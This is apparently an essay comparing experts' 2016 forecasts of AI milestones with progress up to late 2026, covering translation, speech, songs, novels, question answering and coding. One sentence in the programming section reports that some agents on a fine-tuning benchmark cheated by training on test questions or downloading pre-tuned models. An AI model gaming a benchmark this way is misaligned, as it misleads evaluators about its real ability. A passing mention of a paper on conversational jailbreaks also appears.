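The date depends on which languages count as "most popular". Machines led in Chinese and Czech in 2025, but not quite in Arabic. WMT tested the Egyptian dialect, in which Gemini scored only 60.6 and several systems scored below 4, probably because those systems wrote standard Arabic instead. Respondents in 2016 may well have been thinking of standard Arabic. Machines are furthest behind in Icelandic and Estonian, which have too few speakers to count as popular. If the phrase covers the 50 most spoken languages, it includes many with much less text for machines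 to learn from.

The "most types of text" condition is even harder to settle. The English texts in the 2025 human evaluation were news, social media posts, transcripts of speech and an amateur story, with no contracts, patents or medical records. The best system's average score for translation into Estonian ranged from 71 for speech to almost 97 for fiction. Speech probably scored low because the transcripts contained errors. The fiction score overstates the machines' ability, because the organisers had too few stories to pick difficult ones, and judges who look for errors may give high marks to a correct but lifeless translation.

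The 2026 round cannot resolve this because it has no unaided human translations for comparison. WMT (2026) planned to omit human references for many language pairs and encouraged translators to start from machine output for the rest. In the companion task on automatic scoring, WMT described all the references as machine translations that people had edited or that had gone through automatic selection and review.

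AI judges have scored some of the newest models instead. The best systems have now mostly "solved" an older test covering 55 languages and dialects, according to Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026), which found the 2026 WMT texts much harder. On 20 of the 2026 language pairs, *Hy-MT3* reports scores of about 89 out of 100 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and about 67 for Microsoft's ordinary translation service. A DeepSeek model scored highest, at almost 93, but it was also one of the two judges.

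Errors are still common in everyday use, at least in small models. Tencent's previous translation model made at least one accuracy error in 56% of 5,000 real-world samples, and its successor cut the share of samples with mistranslations by 43%. An untrained bilingual person would also make many errors, but nobody has counted them on the same texts.

The best date for this milestone is 2025, when machines matched or beat professionals in most of the large languages tested and came within two points of them in Arabic. Someone who accepts near-equality with professionals and doesn't require a test in Arabic could choose 2024. The experts' median forecast was mid-2024, which was accurate for either date.

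### Reading aloud

The machine must produce a recording of a written passage that "an expert listener" cannot tell from a voice actor's. In 2022 Microsoft reported that its NaturalSpeech program had reached human quality on single sentences. Listeners compared its output with recordings of the volunteer audiobook reader whose voice it was trained on, and their ratings showed no statistically significant difference.

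Later work extended this to copies of many voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) played short clips to ordinary listeners, who judged 58% of the cloned voices and 62% of the real ones to be human. The figure was 41% for synthetic voices that did not imitate a particular person.

None of this quite meets the description. An actor reading a whole page has to vary the pace, build up to a point and keep characters distinct, and a sound engineer may notice a repeated intonation that most people miss. There seems to be no public test with expert listeners and full passages. Machines might well pass such a test today, since ordinary listeners could hardly tell cloned voices from real ones in 2025.

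### Learning a language from films or a single document

Two milestones limit what the system may learn from, much as some of the game milestones limit practice. In one, a system must translate speech in a language that is new to it, given only "unlimited films with subtitles in the new language", though it may train on other languages in the usual way. Grace and colleagues did not say how good the translation must be or make clear which language the subtitles are in. If the subtitles are in the same language as the speech, the system gets no translations and has to work out meanings from the pictures and its knowledge of other languages. English subtitles would make the task much easier.

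OpenAI's Whisper is a partial example of the easier version, because its training data included 125,000 hours of foreign speech with English text. Its translation of Welsh was poor even though the data nominally included about 9,000 hours of it, largely because much of that audio was English mislabeled as Welsh. Developers who want to add a language use every dictionary, website and recording they can find and have no reason to restrict themselves to films, so this milestone may be feasible even though no one has demonstrated it.

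The other milestone is to translate a text from a newly discovered, difficult language into English "as well as a team of human experts", using a single document that exists in both languages. Every word of the text appears in that document.

The nearest experiment, *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023), tested language models on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian Papua and almost no presence on the web. The models received a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how many short strings of letters a translation shared with a reference translation. The best model results were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

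In early 2024 Google put all the materials into a single prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model roughly matched the human learner when translating into Kalamang, but it still did worse when translating from Kalamang, which is what the milestone requires.

These experiments were easier than the milestone because a grammar book explains how the language works and a word list gives meanings directly, while a bilingual document does neither. The human comparison was also with one learner, not a team of experts. The explanations may matter less than one would expect, however. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) separated the book's explanations from its translated examples and found that nearly all the benefit came from the examples, which are all that a bilingual document contains.

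Systems that learn from more than one document also struggle with rare languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a system for 1,600 languages. Human judges rated it on 57 mostly difficult language pairs, and it averaged 3.38 out of 5, where 4 means "really good", compared with 2.67 for the strongest existing systems. The experts' median date for the unknown-language milestone is around the start of 2033, so it may still be reached earlier than they expected.

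### Telephone banking

A machine meets the banking milestone if it serves callers as well as human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans". That includes one-off requests, such as help with part of the bank's website. The system has to reliably understand the caller, follow the bank's rules and change the right records.

In 2024, the year of the experts' median forecast, AI agents were too erratic for this work. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) used a language model to play the customers of a shop and an airline, while the agent under test changed orders and bookings according to written rules. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of completing the same shop task in all eight attempts was below 25%. By late 2025, the best models completed more than four in five of the shop tasks. The customers in these tests typed their requests, and when researchers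 repeated such tests with speech in 2026, voice agents did clearly worse, especially with background noise and varied accents.

Callers may not mind talking to a machine. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human or an AI interviewer. Those who spoke to the AI received 12% more job offers, and 78% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI. However, a job interview follows a script, and the interviewer does not handle transactions in which a mistake could send money to the wrong account.

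Corporate adoption is weak evidence of what the systems can do, and that evidence is mixed. The payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and that customers were as satisfied as before. A year later the company was hiring people again because quality had suffered. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after it introduced a voice bot for phone calls, then reversed the decision and admitted that it still needed the staff.

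People still appear to handle most calls, judging by employment figures. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In the Philippines, however, the industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in call centres and related firms in 2025, according to The Straits Times (November 2026).

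A fall of 5% is much less than one would expect if machines had matched operators in 2024 and companies had switched at once. But banks have reasons to delay adopting even a good system, because they are liable for its mistakes and fraudsters could talk it into a transfer. A well-funded lab could perhaps meet the milestone now if it spent a year working with one bank. No bank seems to have published a comparison of its voice agent with its operators across the full range of calls, so the milestone remains unmet.

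### Where the six ended up

On the stricter dates, the experts' order for these six tasks contains no detectable mistake. Machines transcribed speech first, then translated well enough, and have not clearly done any of the four tasks that the experts placed later. Some of this was luck, since the medians for transcription, translation and banking were within five months of each other. In Levermore's list of median answers from the researchers who had to name a year, banking came first, translation second, and transcription tied with reading aloud and the films. Those answers rank seven pairs of tasks whose actual order is known, and only four of the seven are in the right order.

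Transcription and translation moved up in the overall order and came before Angry Birds, StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari task, which the experts had expected sooner. Telephone banking and the subtitled-films task moved down, behind the explanation of game moves if ChatGPT's fluent explanations count. Reading aloud also moved down under a strict standard, but it would move up, ahead of translation, if single sentences and ordinary listeners were enough. The unknown-language task is still among the last, roughly where the experts put it.

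## Essays, answers to questions, songs and novels

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed requests in fluent prose. In 2016 researchers had expected machines to win at Angry Birds by mid-2019, fold laundry by early 2022 and beat the best StarCraft players by mid-2022, but none of this had happened by the time ChatGPT was released. In his February 2023 review, however, Levermore counted all three question-answering milestones as met, two of which the researchers had not expected until 2026. The school essay milestone was met within weeks.

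| Milestone | Place in 2016 | Median, years from 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid questions, using the web | 7 | 7.2 | Met in 2023; 2022 if the system need not search the web |
| High-grade school history essay | 16 | 9.6 | Met in 2023; 2022 if beating typical students is enough |
| Open-ended factual questions, using the web | 17 | 9.8 | Met in 2023; 2022 if the system need not search the web |
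| Questions that have no settled answer | 18= | 10 | Met in 2022 |
| Song that passes for a given artist's | 21 | 10.8 | Not met as worded |
| US top-40 song | 22 | 11.4 | Not met as far as is known; a song had reached number 58 by August 2026 |
| New York Times bestseller | 29 | 33 | Not met |

### Answering questions

For factoid and open-ended questions, the machine must find answers on the internet and do better than an expert who also has internet access. The questions are easy ones, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain, or why the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave.

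ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out. It answered from what it had learned in training and sometimes made things up. OpenAI had already built WebGPT, a model that could search, and described it in December 2021. WebGPT typed queries into a search engine, opened pages, collected quotations and wrote an answer. Judges preferred its answers 56% of the time to those of people who had done the same research with the same tools but were not experts on the topics. In February 2023 Microsoft connected a stronger OpenAI model to its Bing search engine, which explains the stricter date in the table.

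That date is a judgement, because nobody seems to have tested Bing against experts on questions of this kind. Bing misreported figures from a clothing company's accounts in Microsoft's own launch demonstration. On a strict reading of the word "any", the date could be 2025, when OpenAI reported that a model with web search got 90% on a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier models. But most of those questions are more obscure than the ones in the survey.

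The best comparison with experts comes from medicine. In December 2022, Ayers and colleagues (2023, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) gave ChatGPT 195 questions that doctors had answered on a public web forum. Health professionals who did not know the source of each answer preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of their evaluations. The doctors were volunteers who wrote about 50 words per answer, against about 200 for ChatGPT, so the study did not compare ChatGPT with experts at their best. Still, people who ask an expert a question online usually get answers like the doctors'.

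Questions with no settled answer, such as what causes the demographic transition, only require "good answers". The system doesn't have to beat an expert or search for information. The researchers still expected this milestone last of the three, presumably because they thought such questions were harder than ones with a fact to look up. They are arguably easier for a language model, because a summary of the competing theories is a good answer, and textbooks and encyclopedias are full of such summaries. In a factoid question, a nearly correct number is still wrong.

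### Why one system met several milestones

Alexander reports that his judges credited ChatGPT with five milestones at once. Going by the dates in his table, the five were answering the three kinds of questions, explaining game moves and learning to sort long lists.

This is because OpenAI made it by first training a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Predicting the word after "the poisonous substance in oleander is" requires knowledge of the poison's name. Continuing an essay on whaling requires some information about whaling and about how an essay moves from a claim to its evidence. Nobody chose these skills one by one; the network acquired them because they all reduce the same prediction error.

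A network trained only in this way continues text and does not reliably do what a user wants. It may follow a question with more questions, as a web page might. OpenAI therefore hired people to write good responses to sample requests and trained the network to imitate those responses. Other workers ranked several of the network's responses to the same request. OpenAI trained a second network to predict these rankings, then adjusted the first to produce responses that the second would rank highly.

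After that, answering a question about lizards and writing about whaling differed only in the request. In 2016 a lab would more likely have built a separate system for each task, with its own training data, and the survey's format encouraged respondents to think of the tasks that way. Their forecasts for the essay and the three kinds of questions spanned almost three years, from mid-2023 to mid-2026, but machines met all four milestones within about four months.

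### Grading the essays

The essay milestone requires an AI to write a school history essay good enough to earn high grades, and the essay must also "pass plagiarism detectors". Levermore did not count the milestone as met in February 2023, when ChatGPT was less than three months old and few people had graded its essays under controlled conditions.

*A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold and colleagues, 2023) compared 90 argumentative essays that school students had posted on a web forum for feedback with essays ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. ChatGPT wrote one set with the model it used at its release and another with that model's successor, GPT-4. More than a hundred teachers graded the essays. On a seven-point scale, the students' essays averaged about 3.7, the original ChatGPT's 4.4 and GPT-4's 4.7.

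The students were a fairly weak comparison group, since most were not native speakers of English and were looking for help. The topics were general, such as whether students should learn to cooperate or compete, and required no knowledge of history. An essay can be better than theirs and still get a mediocre grade from a history teacher.

Better evidence on history comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023. OpenAI gave its models the Advanced Placement exam in United States history, which American high-school students take for university credit. Essays count for 40% of the marks, and OpenAI paid outside graders with experience of such essays to mark them. GPT-4 got a 5, the top grade, and the model behind the original ChatGPT got a 4. OpenAI did not publish the essay marks separately, and a candidate who does very well on the other questions can get a 5 with mediocre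 essays. But together with the teachers' grades, the result makes 2023 a reasonable date.

Both models were weaker at essays that needed references. Walters and Wilder (2023) asked them for short papers on 42 topics and looked up every work cited. The original model had invented 55% of the works it cited, and GPT-4 had invented 18%. A careful teacher could fail an essay for invented references, although school essays written in class seldom have references.

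Later evidence from real marking supports the 2023 date. Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted GPT-4's answers to psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, raised no suspicion about 94% of the submissions and on average graded them half a class higher than those of real students. Real students did better in the most advanced module. The exams were all at university level, so they set a higher standard than the milestone does.

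The clause about plagiarism detectors is outdated. In 2016 these detectors compared an essay with a huge store of web pages, articles and old student work, and reported how much of the essay matched. ChatGPT usually writes new sentences, so little of its text matches. In *Will ChatGPT get you caught?*, Khalil and Er (2023) ran 50 ChatGPT essays through two commercial checkers, which rated most of them as largely original.

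Schools then began to use a different kind of detector, which estimates from a text's style whether a machine wrote it. These detectors were unreliable at first. OpenAI's own caught only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, and OpenAI withdrew it after six months. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Detectors have improved since, so an essay that passed in 2023 might fail today. If the milestone included these detectors, it could be met one year and unmet the next. Respondents in 2016 are very unlikely to have meant to include them, since schools were not using them then, so the clause should count as satisfied.

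### Did the experts date the essay exactly?

Alexander's table gives 2023 as both the year the 2016 researchers forecast for the essay milestone and the year AI reached it. He was astonished by the forecast and called it "exactly right".

That forecast comes from only one of the two wordings. Respondents asked for a year gave a 10% chance within two years, 50% within seven and 90% within 15. Those asked for a probability gave 25% within ten years and 50% within 20, as AI Impacts reports. So half of the respondents were exactly right and the other half were 13 years late. The combined median that Grace and colleagues published is 9.6 years, or the start of 2026, which is nearly three years late.

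The sample was also small. Forty-two people answered about the essay, so the median answer of seven years came from about 21 of them. Alexander dated 11 of the 32 milestones, and two of his dates, for the essay and poker, matched the forecast to the year. The forecasts were crowded into a single decade, so one or two such matches could easily be luck. The essay's date is also less certain than the table suggests, because Alexander writes in his introduction that AI started writing school essays in 2022.

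The disagreement between wordings matters more for the order than the three years. Among respondents who named a year, the essay tied with translation for tenth place out of 32, well ahead of assembling Lego. Respondents who named a probability thought 23 of the other 31 milestones likelier than the essay within ten years. They gave Lego 57.5%, laundry 55% and a robot that outruns the best human runners 30%, all higher than the essay. The wording was generally expected to change dates more than order, so the essay is an exception. Its combined place, sixteenth, averages the second group's low ranking with the first group's, which was about right.

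### Telling AI songs from human ones

The experts expected both song milestones in 2027, so neither is overdue. For the song imitating a particular artist, the question's wording had the opposite of its usual effect. Respondents who named a probability gave a 60% chance within ten years, while those who named a year gave a 50% chance in the same period. In a comment on the 2016 results, AI Impacts wondered whether machines that could write hits in the style of Taylor Swift would end the era of superstar musicians.

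By spring 2024 Suno and Udio were offering programs that turned a short written description into a complete song with vocals. Ordinary listeners now have trouble recognising such songs as AI-made. In 2025 the pollster Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, a streaming service. Each person heard three tracks, two of them by AI, and had to say which were which. In its headline about the survey, Mixmag Asia said that 97% of people could not tell AI music from human music.

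That 97% is less impressive than it sounds. If a person has to label all three tracks correctly, someone who tosses a coin for each will fail 87.5% of the time. The result does suggest that most listeners had no useful cues, but it doesn't mean that any single song would fool 97% of people.

Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) used a more sensitive design in *Echoes of Humanity*. They played people pairs of songs, one made with Suno, and asked which was AI-generated. Listeners did about as well as chance when the two songs had little in common, but they were right about two-thirds of the time when the songs were similar in style, often because they noticed something odd in the voice or the sound quality.

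This makes the artist's song milestone harder to meet, because a listener who compares a fake Taylor Swift song with her real ones is in the easier situation. The milestone also requires "experienced listeners", such as fans who know her whole catalogue. There seems to be no public test of that kind. The best-known imitation, "Heart on My Sleeve", imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd and attracted millions of listeners in April 2023, but an anonymous songwriter wrote and sang it and used AI only to change the voice. Suno and Udio try to block requests for named artists, and the major record companies sued both in 2024, so a lab that could meet the milestone has good reason not to show it.

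### AI songs in the charts

The other song milestone requires a system to produce a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" as a complete audio file. A chart seems like an objective test of this, and the obvious choice is the Billboard Hot 100, which combines streams, radio play and sales.

AI songs reached smaller charts first. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an invented country act called Breaking Rust, led Billboard's chart of country download sales. Heise online's *Walk My Walk* reports that it was the first AI-generated song to top a US chart, and that a listener could hardly tell it was made by AI. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand sales can be enough to lead such a chart. Xania Monet, another invented singer, reached number 3 on the gospel chart and, as Relix's *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* reports, first place in R&B download sales. Her creator,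 the poet Telisha Jones, writes the words and uses Suno for the music, so the AI does less than the milestone requires.

The first AI-generated song on the Hot 100 was "Rubberz", released in 2026 by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) reported in early August that it had risen to number 58. Fenix and his producer had denied using AI, but another producer, Medasin, then showed that a program called Treblo easily reproduced the song's vocal style and reused phrases from its lyrics. Fenix responded by publishing the separate vocal and instrumental tracks, but Medasin pointed out that software can extract those from any finished recording. Treblo's detector, which the company says wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000, rated "Rubberz" as very likely made with Treblo. Days later, Fenix admitted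 using AI (Catlin, 2026, *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*).

Number 58 is 18 places short of the top 40 milestone. If "Rubberz" or another song reaches the top 40 in 2026, the milestone will have been met at least a few months before the experts' median of late 2027.

### Good enough to chart

Whether a song reaches the top 40 depends on its quality, but also on who releases it, how much they promote it and whether Billboard allows it on the chart. Fenix already had an audience as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia, and the argument over whether his song was AI-generated gave it months of free publicity. The same song from an unknown artist would probably not have charted.

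Billboard can also decide to keep a song off the Hot 100. In late 2025 the dance track "I Run" earned enough points to chart, but Billboard excluded it. Its producer said that he had sung it himself and changed his voice heavily with software. DJRobBlog took the exclusion to mean that Billboard reserves the Hot 100 for human artists, while its genre charts admit AI acts. A more ordinary explanation is that streaming services had removed the song after complaints that the voice imitated the singer Jorja Smith. "Rubberz" did enter the Hot 100, but its makers were still saying then that people had made it.

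Such barriers suggest that machines are better at songwriting than the charts show, but the huge number of attempts suggests the opposite. Kielty (2026), in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*, reports that AI made or helped to make almost two-fifths of new releases, and that the people submitting them had labelled about a third of those tracks as human work. If only one song out of so many reaches number 58, the typical AI song is far from good enough to chart. Deezer said in 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks made up only about 0.5% of its streams, and that most of those streams were fraudulent.

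The false labels also mean that an AI song may already have reached the top 40 without anyone noticing. Many hits now contain some AI because ordinary studio software includes it. Stereogum mentions a recent Charli XCX track that used an AI sampling tool. Such songs do not count, because the system has to produce the whole song. But if Fenix had used a less recognisable program, "Rubberz" might still pass for his own work.

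The song milestone was probably feasible by 2026 in the survey's sense. In a year, a rich lab could generate many thousands of songs, test them on listeners and give the best one to a famous singer to release. No one has publicly done this, so the milestone remains unmet in the actual order.

### Novels

In 2016 the researchers thought a bestseller would be much harder for AI to write than a hit song. To reach the milestone, an AI must write a novel or short story "good enough" for the New York Times bestseller list. Respondents who named a year gave AI an even chance of doing this within 30 years. Those who named a probability gave it a 1% chance within ten years, the lowest figure for any milestone, below even the 5% for publishable theorems.

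Readers already prefer some short passages by AI to passages by trained writers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked 28 writers from leading creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words, and had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do the same. Experts and ordinary readers then compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who had written them.

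When the AI wrote from ordinary prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the human. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author. After this training, the experts preferred the AI's excerpts, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and about 8 for resemblance to the author. The training also removed most of the stock phrases that make AI writing recognisable. A detector that had flagged 97% of the ordinary AI excerpts flagged only 3% of the new ones.

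The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a less formal test on his blog in August 2025. He and three other published novelists each wrote a story of a few hundred words about a demon, and GPT-5 wrote four more. Readers who voted on the eight stories could not reliably tell which ones GPT-5 had written, and on average they rated its stories slightly higher. The voters were self-selected blog readers, and the novelists usually write much longer works.

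A novel is roughly 200 times as long as the excerpts in either test. Its writer has to keep track of what each character knows, plant details that matter chapters later and hold a reader's interest for many hours. Good sentences do not guarantee any of this. There seems to be no blind study in which readers finished whole novels by people and by machines, so the excerpts are weak evidence about whether AI can write a bestseller.

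The best-seller list is an even worse test of quality than the music charts. It ranks books by weekly sales, and people buy many of them because of the author's name. A famous novelist could probably get a dull machine-written book onto the list, while most good first novels never come near it. Single short stories almost never appear there, although the milestone allows them. Publishers also have a reason to avoid machine-written books, since American copyright does not protect text that a machine wrote on its own. No book known to be mainly the work of AI seems to have made the list, but after "Rubberz" it would be rash to assume that an author would admit it.

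Later respondents expected an AI-written bestseller much sooner. The first combined forecast was for 2049. Among respondents who named a year, the date moved 14 years closer, from 2046 in the 2016 survey to 2032 in the 2022 survey, according to Alexander's tables. This shift came before ChatGPT was released, perhaps because language models such as GPT-3 could already write passable paragraphs. In its summary of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts put the new combined forecast at about 2030 and said that the expected wait had fallen by more than half in a year. The 2022 respondents' combined forecast must therefore have been more than 13 years away, in the second half of the 2030s.

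The drop for the bestseller is unlikely to be noise. The six-year shift among respondents who named a year has a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 9.7 years, which makes it the most statistically secure change Grace and colleagues found across the 32 milestones. The drop also moved the bestseller just ahead of Lego, which in 2016 the researchers had expected almost 25 years before the bestseller.

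## Programming and AI research

In 2016 the researchers expected a machine to fold laundry before it could write a few lines of simple Python. Only two of the original milestones concern programming. One is learning to sort lists of numbers, and the other is writing code for an algorithm such as quicksort, a standard sorting method taught in introductory programming courses. In 2023 the organisers added five much larger tasks from software and AI research.

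| Milestone | Place in the predicted order | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to sort much longer lists | 5th of 31 in 2016 | 2022 | Not met as worded; 2021 if writing a sorting program counts |
| Simple Python code | 10th= of 31 in 2016 | 2024 | Met in 2021 |
| Payment website | 14th of 39 in 2023 | By 2028 | Met in 2025 |
| Fine-tuning a language model | 18th of 39 in 2023 | By 2028 | Met in 2025 |
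| Finding and patching a security flaw | 33rd of 39 in 2023 | By 2033 | Met in 2025 |
| Replicating a machine-learning study | 35th of 39 in 2023 | After 2033 | 2025 if running the original code is enough; strict date uncertain |
| Writing a conference paper | 37th of 39 in 2023 | After 2033 | 2025 if people may make the figures; strict date uncertain |

### Learning to sort

In 2015, a neural network that had learned to sort lists of 20 numbers usually failed on lists of 200, because it had learned patterns that hold for short lists rather than a procedure that works at any length. To meet the sorting milestone, a machine must learn to sort lists much longer than any in its training data, "without being given the form of the solution". To illustrate this condition, Grace and colleagues cited a program that could already sort longer lists, but whose makers had trained it on step-by-step records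 of sorting, which showed it much of the method.

Levermore counted the milestone as met because of a 2020 program that sorted up to a billion numbers more than three times as fast as a standard C++ routine. The program learns how the numbers are distributed and uses this to guess where each one belongs in the sorted list. But people designed the rest of the procedure, so they had already given the program the form of the solution.

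Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT, which can write a sorting program that works on a list of any length. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the survey's organisers, objected that language models should not count. The survey's own example supports his objection, because if a record of sorting steps reveals the solution, so do the thousands of sorting programs in ChatGPT's training text.

The closest result on the strict reading is probably in a 2023 paper by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, who trained a network on short lists without showing it intermediate steps. The network sorted lists four times as long almost perfectly, but four times is hardly "much larger". Few people have worked on the problem since language models began to write sorting programs, so the milestone may be neglected rather than hard. If writing the program does count, the milestone was met in 2021 by an earlier OpenAI model, not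 in 2022 by ChatGPT.

### Writing quicksort

That model was Codex, which OpenAI described in July 2021. OpenAI further trained a GPT language model on 159 gigabytes of Python from public code repositories. On 164 short programming problems written for the test, Codex solved 29% at the first attempt, and for 70% of them at least one of 100 attempts was correct. Quicksort is about as hard as a typical problem in that set and far more familiar.

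The survey describes a system that is "given only" a specification of a sorted list and several examples of lists undergoing quicksort. Stein-Perlman thought the words "given only" ruled out Codex, which had been trained on many quicksort programs. Levermore thought they described the request, not the training data.

Levermore's reading is more natural, because no system can write readable Python without having seen a lot of it, and the description does not say which programs the training data must leave out. But a system that already knew quicksort would not need examples of it at work, so the organisers evidently imagined a machine that works out the method from those examples. DeepMind's AlphaDev came closer to that in 2023, when it discovered new sorting routines by trial and error, but it wrote low-level processor instructions for very short lists. The milestone has no clear date on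 Stein-Perlman's reading.

If 2021 is taken as the date, the experts' median forecast was three years too late, and they had the two programming milestones in the wrong order. Their mistake is understandable, because in 2016 a common way to have a machine write a program from examples was to search through possible programs for one that fitted, and the number of candidates multiplies with every added line. Codex avoided this search by imitating code that people had written.

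### Websites and fine-tuning

Respondents to the 2023 survey answered in October, when language models could write short functions but could hardly repair a large program. That month a group led by Princeton researchers published SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects, and the best model solved 2% of them. Scale AI released a harder version, SWE-Bench Pro, in September 2025, and the leading models solved about 23% of its problems. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 solved 80% of them, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

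The machine must build the whole payment website from a set of specifications, including "secure payment integration". This is easier than it sounds, because most small shops send the customer to a page run by a payment company and never handle card numbers. The shop's program creates the order, sends it to the payment company and waits for a message that the customer has paid. The program must check where that message came from, because otherwise anyone could fake a payment.

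Early coding models often made mistakes of that kind. *BaxBench* (2025) had models write the server side of web applications. The best model produced a working program 62% of the time, and testers could break into about half of the programs that worked. In early 2026 the payment company Stripe tested agents on realistic tasks using its own service. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 92% on tasks that covered both the visible site and the server, though it did not have to build these from scratch. OpenAI says that its later GPT-6 Astra can create a website and check that all the site's features work.

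A person still has to open an account with the payment company, because the law requires an identifiable business, but it seems fair to treat the account details as part of the specifications. Nobody seems to have published a test of exactly this milestone, so the 2025 date is a judgement based on what coding agents could do by the end of that year.

The evidence for fine-tuning is more direct. *PostTrainBench*, released in December 2025, gives an agent a small model, one powerful chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. The best agent in early 2026 averaged 23% across the benchmarks, compared with 51% for the developers' own fine-tuned versions of the models. But the milestone requires only an improvement, and one agent beat the developers by 89% to 67% on a test of using software tools.

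Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had tuned. Those attempts should not count, but enough others succeeded without cheating. The milestone sets no minimum improvement, so a less capable agent could probably have met it in 2024 by improving some benchmark score.

### Finding and patching flaws

The researchers expected the security milestone to come well after these two. It requires a machine to find and patch a flaw in widely used open-source software.

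Google announced in November 2024 that its Big Sleep agent had found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program installed on billions of devices. This met only the half of the milestone that involves finding a flaw, because SQLite's developers wrote the fix. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that both find and fix flaws. Seven teams' systems searched, without human help, widely used open-source programs into which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average.

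The teams had spent two years building these systems, but the milestone restricts human input only once the task begins. The contest is fairly strong evidence that the milestone was met in 2025, less than two years after the survey.

General-purpose models have since caught up with the purpose-built systems, at least at finding flaws. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. People still checked the reports and decided what to change, but that is a sensible precaution for a browser with hundreds of millions of users, not evidence that the model could not have done this work alone.

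### Replicating studies and writing papers

A replication of a machine-learning study counts only if it meets the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, a yearly event in which teams test the central claims of published papers. Teams may reuse the original authors' code, and reviewers judge the teams' reports.

Agents do much better when they are given that code. *PaperBench*, which OpenAI published in April 2025, does not provide it. Agents had to rebuild 20 papers from a leading conference from scratch, and the best met only 21% of the grading criteria. Even doctoral students met only 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours. *CORE-Bench*, from Princeton, supplies the code and asks the agent to get it running and answer questions about the results. The best agent solved 21% of its hardest tasks in 2024. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of its makers, declared the test solved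 after Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95%.

An agent that gets old code to run has done much of what a replication team does, but the team also chooses which claims to test, varies the conditions and argues for a conclusion. The milestone was therefore partly met in 2025, though a strict judge would not count it as met until reviewers had accepted a complete report.

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system for peer review at an ICLR conference workshop, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. But workshops accept most submissions, and Sakana's staff had picked the three from a larger batch.

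A few months later Zochi, a system from the start-up Intology, got a paper into the main programme of ACL, the leading conference on language processing, which accepts about one submission in five. The paper describes a method for getting language models to break their safety rules through conversation. People made the figures and corrected some formatting, which are the least scientific parts of a paper, but their help means that Zochi did not strictly work "without more input from humans".

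One acceptance is also weaker evidence than it seems. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A machine that produces many mediocre papers will therefore eventually have one accepted. But the milestone requires only a paper that "could be accepted", so 2025 is a defensible date.

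The experts' predicted dates for these five jobs spanned more than a decade. If the job descriptions are read loosely, machines did all five in a single year, so there is no actual order to compare with the predicted one. The same coding agents can attempt most of these jobs, and the jobs differ mainly in how many steps the agent must complete without an error that ruins the result.

### Time horizons

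METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this kind of progress directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main statistic, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, then records which tasks a model completes and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

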